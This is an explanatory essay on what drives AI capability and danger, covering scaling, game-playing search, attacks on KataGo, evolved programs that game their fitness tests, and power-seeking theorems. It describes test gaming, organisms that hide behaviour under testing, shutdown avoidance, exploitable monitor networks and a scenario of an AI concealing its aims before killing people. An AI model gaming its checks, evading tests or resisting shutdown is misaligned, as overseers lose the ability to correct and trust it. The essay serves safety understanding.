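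The Chinchilla formula does not show what mechanism produces few-shot learning, so researchers had to look inside networks to find out. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied small language models and found parts they called induction heads. An induction head searches the earlier text for the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "Dursley" came after "Mr" earlier in a text, it makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mr". The models became much better at using earlier text during the same short stretch of training in which these heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot form standard induction heads, showed no such jump until the researchers changed the models' design to make it possible. In large models, the evidence that induction heads cause this improvement is mostly correlational.

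This makes loss a limited measure of danger. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that the figures could help the industry pace its progress. A base model has been pretrained but not trained further, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7. Falling perplexity would be useful evidence of growing capability, but it would not show whether a model plans or capture what developers add afterwards with reinforcement learning.

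### Transformers and older networks

GPT-3 is a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. To predict the next token, a transformer can directly use every earlier token in its window. Older recurrent networks, of which the LSTM was the most successful, process one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary. If scale were all that mattered, an LSTM with the same amount of computation should do about as well.

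Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared LSTMs with transformers in 2020. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers of the same size. But the LSTMs' predictions stopped improving after about the first hundred tokens, while the transformers' kept improving as they had more text to look back on. The exact shape of the transformer mattered much less. One with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers.

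Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect of design in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed the main innovations from small models and found that they explained less than a factor of 10. A survey of other innovations added less than another factor of 10. The team found most of the remaining gain by training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster as computation grew, so its advantage was small in small models but increased with scale. By extrapolating, they accounted for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to transformers.

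As a made-up example, suppose that the avoidable loss falls as C^−0.06 for a transformer and C^−0.05 for an LSTM, where C is the amount of computation. One unit of C is a small amount at which the two designs do equally well. To match a transformer that uses C units, the LSTM needs C^1.2 units, which is ten times as much computation when C is 100,000 and a hundred times as much when C is 10 billion.

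Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated well beyond the models they trained, so their total is uncertain. But if the exponents do differ, it makes little sense to divide the progress between scale and architecture, because the architecture determined how much a given increase in scale improved performance.

The transformer is also not the only design that scales well. Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba (2023), a newer relative of recurrent networks, matched transformers with twice as many weights in tests of models with up to about 3 billion weights. But like older recurrent networks, it has a memory of fixed size, and Samy Jelassi and colleagues found in 2024 that transformers are much better than such designs at copying text from the prompt. This probably matters for few-shot learning, which depends on looking back at the examples.

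Some evidence also suggests that faster growth in scale does not explain the most recent gains. Noahpinion quotes a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the acceleration in Anthropic's models in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check the report because it used Anthropic's private data and its own capability index. Computation was still growing in this period, and the finding concerns only the acceleration.

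### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Researchers kept putting their own understanding of chess, speech or vision into their programs, which helped for a while but held the programs back as computers became cheaper.

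Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning, though people often cite it in support of large neural networks. His examples include the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, which relied on massive search, and the winning speech recognition methods of the 1970s, which were statistical models that learned from data, not neural networks. These examples support the idea that the power comes from optimisation in general at least as well as the idea that it comes from networks. But people designed the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a good design can help more as computation grows.

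In 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models are not a good example of his lesson. They use a huge amount of computation, but they also depend on human knowledge in the form of text, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He also said that they lack goals. He defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and he did not accept Patel's suggestion that predicting the next token might count as a goal, because a prediction does not change the world.

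This describes GPT-3's training well. It is less convincing for later models, which developers have also trained by reinforcement learning to complete tasks. It also isn't reassuring about danger, because if Sutton is right that intelligence requires goals, developers who want more intelligent systems will have to build ones with goals.

### How general the ability is

Scale might improve many separate skills or one general ability. Psychologists face the same question about people. Those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called g.

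Language models show the pattern too. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor. Models with more weights tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) studied about 100 public models and found that one dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation in their benchmark scores, and three dimensions for about 97%. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) preferred three factors to one for 29 models, and interpreted the factors as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

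A general factor is weaker evidence than it may appear. Newer cars are faster, safer and quieter than cars from the 1950s, so a study of cars from every decade would find a strong general factor of car quality, even though no single part of a car produces it. Newer language models likewise combine more weights, more training text and better training. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise even if the mind consists of many independent abilities, as long as each test draws on a large, overlapping sample of them.

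Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. It assigns each model one capability level and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit the scores. On this index, GPT-4 scored about 126 on its release in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The index is useful for comparing models that took different tests. But Epoch's method assumes that one number can describe a model, so the index's steady rise is not evidence for that assumption.

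The scale used to measure intelligence is another difficulty. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* criticises a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The claim assumes that equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of intelligence, which nobody has established. Claims about exponential progress have the same problem. Since 2024, Epoch's index has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year, while METR's estimate of the length of task that models can complete has doubled every few months, though both can describe the same systems.

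Users notice unevenness that a single number does not show. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, seemed to Zvi to have become more intelligent but worse in many of the ways that make a model useful. This is one person's judgement, but it fits the finding that a general factor leaves part of the variation unexplained.

### Pinker and Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander have argued about these questions since 2022. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, by the computer scientist Aaronson (2022), describes an email discussion about whether larger versions of GPT-3 could eventually do all human intellectual work. Pinker and three others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

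The dispute resumed on 20 September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that formal debates reward clever put-downs more than truth. He repeated his view that most AI doom scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which a machine turns our bodies into paperclips. The first of the letter's four arguments was that people who expect doom treat intelligence as an amount of power, which they extrapolate from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker considers any intelligent system "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but not others", and one that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

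Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* on 6 October that his case does not need a theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass humans. He accepted that progress will eventually level off, but saw no good argument that it will do so just below human ability.

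Alexander also reviewed Pinker's past predictions. In 2022, language models could fail to work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid such failures, but GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker wrote of language models' progress, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", and Alexander responded with a chart of their later progress. Alexander also cited studies that found a general factor in rats and other animals. He argued that AI systems show one as well, since the models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in those skills.

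Pinker replied on 23 November with a much longer essay. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with the scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until it seems safe, brings peace and prosperity, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. Pinker pointed out that the forecast's most likely year was about six weeks away, though the authors' median dates were later. He also questioned Alexander's estimates that the chance of AI causing human extinction is between one in five and one in three.

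In the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points". In her account, Pinker again calls intelligence a mechanism and treats AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity as a safeguard against disaster, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. She has both men agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation.

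Alexander is right about the forecasts. Pinker expected particular failures to persist and they did not, which is a reason to doubt his judgement about where the limits are. Training on human writing also shows no sign of limiting a network to human performance. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predict the next token better than people do. But the series of GPT models is a poor test of scale alone, because OpenAI also changed the data and the training methods.

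The correlations that Alexander cites are also a poor test of Pinker's claim about mechanisms. If Thomson was right, a mind made of many separate mechanisms would still produce a general factor. Alexander needs only the scores to keep rising together, whatever the reason. Pinker's point about observation also still holds. Alexander mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, but a mathematician can work on that without experiments. Designing a new drug or a weapon requires them, and their speed may limit even a very intelligent system.

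Pinker has also long argued that people confuse intelligence with a will to dominate. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he wrote that the two go together in humans because we evolved through competition, and that intelligence itself does not require a wish for power. Shermer (2026) discusses the same question with Pinker in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, a podcast episode of 27 November. GPT-3 supports Pinker's argument up to a point, because it gained a wide range of abilities from training that did not reward it for any outcome in the world.

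Instrumental convergence means that a system with an ordinary task might protect its access to computers because it needs them to finish, even if it has no wish for power. Benchmark scores measure how well a model does its tasks, and neither the general factor nor the Chinchilla law shows whether training a model to pursue goals would lead it to seek power.

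## AlphaZero and Stockfish: how much comes from the network and how much from search

Unlike GPT-3, a chess or Go program has a goal, which is to win. The strongest programs have two parts that researchers can test separately: an evaluation, which estimates who is winning, and a search through possible moves. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a neural network for its evaluation. Stockfish, a free chess program, relied on a hand-coded evaluation until 2020.

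### How the programs choose a move

AlphaZero grew out of AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. For any position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess at the best one, and a single number for the expected result. A method called Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to build a tree of possible continuations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop of three steps, which the program ran 1,600 times per move during training:

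1. Start at the current position and follow moves through the tree until reaching a position that the network has not yet evaluated.
2. Run the network once on that position and store its outputs.
3. Go back along the path and update two figures for each move on it: the number of visits, and the average value of the positions reached through it.

The program then plays the move with the most visits. In the first step, it follows the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average value so far and

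U = c × P × √(visits to all moves here) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

P is the network's probability for the move, and c sets how much the program explores. In a made-up example, c is 1 and there have been 100 visits. A move with P = 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.52 gets 0.52 + 0.06 = 0.58. A move with P = 0.1, 4 visits and an average value of 0.45 gets 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65, so the next visit goes to the second move even though its results have been worse. The second move's U shrinks as it gets more visits, and if its results stay bad, the search goes back to the first move.

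Classical Stockfish had a much simpler evaluation. It described a position by features chosen by chess experts, such as the remaining pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, then gave each a weight and added them up. This sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so the program played out any captures before evaluating the position. It assumed that each side would choose its best move, and it used alpha-beta pruning to skip lines that could not affect the choice. Suppose one move leaves White slightly ahead, and Black can answer another by winning White's queen. The program doesn't need to examine Black's other answers to the second move, because that move is already worse than the first.

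Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80 thousand. They suggest that a network might work better with AlphaZero's kind of search because it averages over many positions, so errors in different directions tend to cancel. A network makes occasional large errors, and a search that always takes the best-looking line can carry the largest one straight to the final choice.

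### Playing without the search

The clearest separation of network from search comes from AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind entered it in a tournament twice, once with its search and once as a bare network that always played its most probable move. The bare network had an Elo rating of 3,055 and the full program 5,185. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points below an opponent has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

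Under the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points below an opponent should win about 24% of their games. The gap here is 2,130 points, so the bare network would win about one game in 210,000. Nobody played that many games, so the estimate depends on results against programs of intermediate strength, and the formula may not be accurate for such a large gap.

Without search, the network was still a good player. It was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015 using a search run on 176 graphics processors.

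The 2,130 points also can't be credited entirely to search, because the strength of the search depends on the network that guides it. In another test, Silver and colleagues kept the search and the training games the same but replaced the network design from an earlier version of AlphaGo with a new one. The new design added roughly 1,200 points, partly because it ran faster.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison in chess and included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's approach. A network can choose a move either by taking the one it rates most probable or by using its estimate of the expected result.

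| Program | Most probable move | Best expected result | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not reported | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added 440 to 693 points in chess, but the chess and Go ratings are not comparable, because the chess programs ran only 400 simulations per move and frequent draws compress chess ratings. A better network can also make up for a lack of search, as Leela's network without search was only 52 points below AlphaZero with search.

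### Changing the evaluation

AlphaZero's best-known result is a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in full in *AlphaZero*. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, and the other 839 were draws, according to Pete in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. Its score was 57%, a lead of about 50 Elo points. AlphaZero won while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, so a good evaluation can compensate for a much smaller search. But the match doesn't isolate the network's contribution, since the programs also used different search methods and hardware.

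A later change to Stockfish came closer to a controlled experiment. In August 2020 its developers kept the alpha-beta search and added a small neural network as an alternative way to evaluate positions. The network was designed to run quickly on ordinary processors, but the program still searched only about half as many positions per second. The Chessprogramming wiki nevertheless reports a gain of at least 80 Elo in the developers' tests. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, gives a larger figure for the first full release with the network, but that release included other changes.

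The network kept improving, and the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation in August 2023. The hand-written evaluation was by then about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to a Stockfish wiki page reposted on the chess site Lichess. This supports the case for learned features, because the search method stayed the same. But even without a network, the 2018 version of Stockfish was already much stronger than any human player.

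Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the developers trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth". The network learned to predict the evaluation that a search from each position had produced, so some of the improvement it brought came from that earlier searching.

### Storing search in a network

AlphaGo Zero's training also stored the results of search, and did so repeatedly. The program played against itself and searched before every move. It then adjusted the network to reduce

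loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the search's probability, based on how often the search visited that move. The last term keeps the weights, θ, small. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the search gave it 60%, training raises the network's probability. The next search then starts from a better guess and can improve on it.

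So the bare network rated 3,055 had already been trained on the results of a great deal of search, from 29 million practice games. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train, so the results of search were better training material than human experts' moves.

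Ruoss and colleagues tested how much of what search finds a network can learn. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second scoring each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken about 24 years on a single processor. They trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the scores. To play, the program ran the network on every legal move and chose the one with the highest predicted score. This is technically a search one move deep, but the program never examined the opponent's replies.

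In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. Larger networks played better, but the gains shrank as size increased. In the researchers' own tournament, a network with 9 million weights was rated 2,025, one with 136 million was rated 2,259, and the largest was rated 2,299.

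Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated 2,299, nearly 600 points below its rating against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that programs play on in lost positions where people would resign. The network was bad at finishing won games because a mate in three and a mate in five both counted as a certain win, so it could switch between plans. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose the move once the game was practically won. In their tournament, the version of Stockfish that had supplied the scores was rated 412 points above the largest network, which implies that the network would score about 8% against it.

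*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) presents a later network, designed specifically for chess, that outplayed Ruoss and colleagues' network at a similar size. One example is a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out however long the other side tries to break through. The network found the only move that draws and correctly judged the position to be a draw. Fortresses are difficult for search because looking more moves ahead never reaches a decisive result.

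The distinction between network and search is therefore partly about when the search took place. This makes it harder to judge how dangerous a system is by checking its code for a search, because its network may contain the results of billions of earlier searches or may do some searching internally. Researchers have found signs of internal search in one of Leela's networks. A goal-directed program is weaker without its search, but it may still play well enough to beat nearly everyone.

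Ruoss and colleagues argue that a network trained on a fixed source of scores is unlikely to do much better than that source, so it has little potential to develop unexpected abilities. They contrast this with self-play and reinforcement learning. In AlphaGo Zero, each improvement in the network improved the search that produced its next training data, and no human or program set an upper limit on the network's strength.

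### Why a superhuman optimiser can be harmless

By Yudkowsky's measure, AlphaZero and Stockfish are powerful optimisers, yet nobody worries that either will take over the world.

Alexander Turner raised a similar point in the discussion that followed Yudkowsky's 2021 conversations. Yudkowsky had said that every output of an AI has effects on the world. Turner replied that the same is true of a program that plays Pac-Man, but even a perfect Pac-Man player would be harmless. He thought the question was when an AI starts reasoning about things that put people in the way of its best plans.

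AlphaZero's design confines it to chess. It can choose only legal chess moves, it predicts their consequences using the rules of chess, and its training rewards only the result of the game. Unplugging the opponent's computer might win a game on time, but the search can't include it because it isn't a chess move and the rules don't cover electricity. More computing power would make AlphaZero better at chess without adding this option.

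AlphaZero has a neural network and optimises strongly, but it is harmless because it can only choose moves in a game. Classical Stockfish, which had no network, was harmless for the same reason. So neither strong optimisation nor a neural network is enough to make a system dangerous. These programs are weak evidence about systems with a wider range of actions, though. A language model that can run commands on an internet-connected computer can take actions that affect people, and its training data describes the world it would be acting in.

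The method is not limited to board games. DeepMind used the same algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), training it separately on each. AlphaZero needed the exact rules of each game, and no such rules exist for the real world. But DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, learned its own model of a game and used it to plan. Restricting a system to a narrow domain makes it safer, but developers give up that restriction when they want a system that can do many kinds of useful work.

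### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, was trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained a second program to beat it. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the weights.

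The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule about when KataGo could pass and trained a new attacker. It learned to get KataGo to build a large group of stones in a loop, then surrounded and captured the group before KataGo defended it. Training this attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the attacker played ordinary Go so badly that amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned this attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

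More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million. At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

This may be because averaging cancels errors only when they differ between positions. If the network wrongly rates the loop as safe in almost every position where it appears, the average is wrong too. The search would have to reach the capture itself to correct the mistake, and the network may direct it towards other moves.

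Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was already in place, as KataGo's developer had added examples of the loop attack to its training. For the second, the team alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, the same type of network as AlexNet. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

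| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| More examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table were versions of the loop trick. A different attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move. The defences did mean that attacks took more resources, and some attacks failed against deeper search. The one that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. The defended programs also dealt well with attacks they had already faced, but they were weak against new variations, which people find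 no harder to handle than the original.

The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect either AlphaZero-style training, in which a program plays only against opponents like itself, or deep learning in general. We can't tell which from this case, because no Go program without a network is strong enough for comparison. Before AlphaGo, programs that combined tree search with hand-written features had reached only strong amateur level.

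The attacks support Conjecture's worry that people cannot tell when a network will fail. KataGo had played millions of games at a superhuman level, and its results showed no sign of a mistake that a novice could learn to avoid. Its moves were still aimed at winning, so the failure came from a lack of competence and not from a wrong goal. Such weaknesses in a more capable system might even help people stop it, if they could find them first.

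But the same weakness could also affect the networks used to control other AI systems. Developers already use networks to score a model's answers during training and to watch for bad behaviour afterwards. A system that optimises for a high score from such a network is in the same position as the program that attacked KataGo, and may find mistakes in it that ordinary testing missed.

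## Evolved programs: goal optimisation without a neural network

KataGo and the program that learned to beat it both relied on neural networks, so their games can't show whether a system without one would exploit a weakness in the same way. Evolutionary algorithms allow that comparison because they can optimise ordinary code or plans for wiring a circuit, as well as neural networks. A researcher starts with a population of candidates, scores each one with a formula called the fitness function, copies the highest scorers with random changes, and repeats this for many generations.

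*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised the people running them. The cases below did not involve neural networks, though some of the best-known cases in the paper did. For example, small neural networks controlled the simulated creatures that fell over instead of learning to walk.

### Passing the tests

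GenProg is a program that repairs other programs. Its users write a set of tests, and the fitness of a candidate repair is the number of tests it passes. GenProg creates more new candidates from the ones that pass more tests. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

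In another repair experiment, fitness depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate perfect marks. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, using a simulator that penalised large forces on the plane and pilot. The winning programs braked so violently that the force value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so they got a perfect score for a landing that would have been disastrous in reality.

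None of this required understanding the tests. The changes to the code were random, and there are probably many more ways to edit a program so that it returns nothing than so that it sorts correctly. Language models trained by reinforcement learning also game their tests, but they can read the tests first.

Charles Ofria's experiment is closer to what people fear from advanced AI. His digital organisms were short programs that copied themselves, with occasional mutations. Organisms that performed certain computing tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. To study a different effect, Ofria tried to stop replication rates from rising. After each mutation, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

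Replication rates stayed level at first, then started to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so the test deleted none of them. He then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but some organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent while the organisms were running normally.

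The organisms were unaware of the test. It deleted the fast organisms it could detect, so the fast ones that survived were those it couldn't. Developers who keep changing an AI system until it passes a safety test could select for hidden faults in the same way, whether or not the system is a neural network and whether or not it intends to deceive anyone.

### The circuit that became a radio

Evolution can also exploit the physical world. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, from ten transistors. A computer connected the transistors through a grid of switches, measured the output of each arrangement, and bred new arrangements from the best. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second, and the fitness function was

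fitness = a + k × (f_min ÷ f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 samples, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency sampled, f_min ÷ f_max, is 1 if the signal is perfectly steady. The last factor is largest when the frequency is on target. At 60 cycles per second or below, only the strength counted. Transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance, so Layzell had to reward a strong output, even if it was noise, to give evolution something to build on.

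Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, by picking up radio signals from computers in the laboratory and amplifying them. Nobody had given the circuits a radio receiver or expected them to need one, but the metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The signals stayed steady enough during the two milliseconds of sampling for the circuits to score well.

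Some of the successful oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors in one circuit with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%. Bird and Layzell could not establish exactly how these circuits worked, partly because they could not probe inside the switches. A simulation of the design also failed to oscillate.

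The ten-transistor circuit was tiny compared with a language model, and people knew what every part was. It was still hard to understand, because evolution had selected it for its output and not for having parts with separate, recognisable jobs. This matters for Conjecture's argument that neural networks are dangerous because nobody can understand them, since other evolved systems can be hard to understand too. Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase "grown, not crafted" applies to the circuit just as well. Bird and Layzell note that engineers can make evolved circuits more transparent by restricting what evolution may use, but they then lose some of the benefits of unusual designs.

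Optimisation without a neural network is therefore enough to game a measure, if the measure has a loophole that the process can reach. Replacing networks with another kind of optimiser would not remove this problem. It is uncertain how common the problem is, because Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. They suspect, though, that evolution most often surprises researchers through a mismatch between the intended measure and the actual one.

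It is much less clear that such systems could ever have been dangerous. They mostly wasted researchers' time, and in the GenProg cases the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. No program evolved without a network has come close to the general ability of a modern language model. Perhaps optimisation causes the trouble, but only neural networks make it strong enough to threaten anyone.

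### Instrumental convergence

The usual argument that stronger optimisers would be dangerous is instrumental convergence, which doesn't involve neural networks either. Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The aims usually listed are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, self-improvement and acquiring resources.

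Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system that proves mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. A system whose goal was to do nothing would have no use for money, so the claim covers a wide range of goals but not all of them.

Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both claims are true, a very intelligent system's goals may not include human welfare, and whatever its goals are, it will have some reason to take resources that people need and to stop them from switching it off.

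Evolution has produced something resembling one of the aims on the list, resistance to change, without any planning. Early researchers who evolved computer programs found that the programs kept growing, and that much of the added code did nothing. When a program is full of junk code, a random change usually hits the junk, so the program's offspring usually work as well as it did. Selection therefore favoured programs that were hard to alter. These programs weren't trying to preserve anything, but people who later wanted to change them had the same practical problem as if they had been.

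### A theorem about power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the argument into mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions, whose results may be partly random. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The policy could be a neural network, a search algorithm or a lookup table.

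They define the power of a state s as an average over many possible reward functions R:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from s, when reward at each step counts γ times as much as reward at the step before. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front converts the total into an amount per step. A state has high power if an optimal agent there could do well with many different goals.

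Suppose an agent can either accept permanent shutdown or carry on and then settle permanently in one of three other states, A, B or C. It maximises only its long-run average reward, so only the reward of its final state matters. Each of the four end states gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1. If shutdown gets 0.6, A gets 0.2, B gets 0.9 and C gets 0.5, the agent should carry on and settle in B.

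Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best policy avoids shutdown three times in four. In the limit where the future counts as much as the present, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The state with A, B and C still available has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

The agent usually avoids shutdown because most of the states it could end up in are not shutdown. It does so without any fear of death or the will to dominate that Pinker doubts machines would have. In Turner and colleagues' larger example, the game Pac-Man, a player who dies at once reaches one end state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands.

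The theorem starts with any reward function, random or not, and considers every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If the four end states have rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 arrangements. Shutdown has the 10 in six of them, and the agent earns more by avoiding shutdown in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that, in a large class of environments, avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least as many arrangements as accepting it. They infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

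### Which rewards, and which agents

Counting arrangements gives them all equal weight, but people don't choose an AI system's rewards at random. The small example gives quite different results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that the best policy avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| Three other end states, independent rewards | 75% |
| A thousand other end states, independent rewards | 99.9% |
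| Three other end states that always share one reward | 50% |
| Agent cares only about the reward at the next step | 50% |
| Designers make shutdown best nine times in ten, otherwise rewards are random | 7.5% |

The shared-reward case matters because similar outcomes usually have similar value. If A, B and C are three almost identical rooms, an agent that dislikes one will probably dislike them all, so having three gives it little extra reason to carry on. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

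They also show that more power isn't always better, even for an optimal agent. In one example, the agent can move to a state with a power of 0.75 or to one with a power of 0.67, but the more powerful state is the right choice only one time in three. It keeps three end states available and the alternative keeps two of the same three, so moving to the more powerful state is a detour unless the extra end state is the best one.

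Turner and colleagues point out that agents in real tasks usually can't observe the whole situation and that learned policies are rarely optimal, so their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli tried to narrow this gap between theory and real systems by replacing optimality with retargetability, which means roughly that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another.

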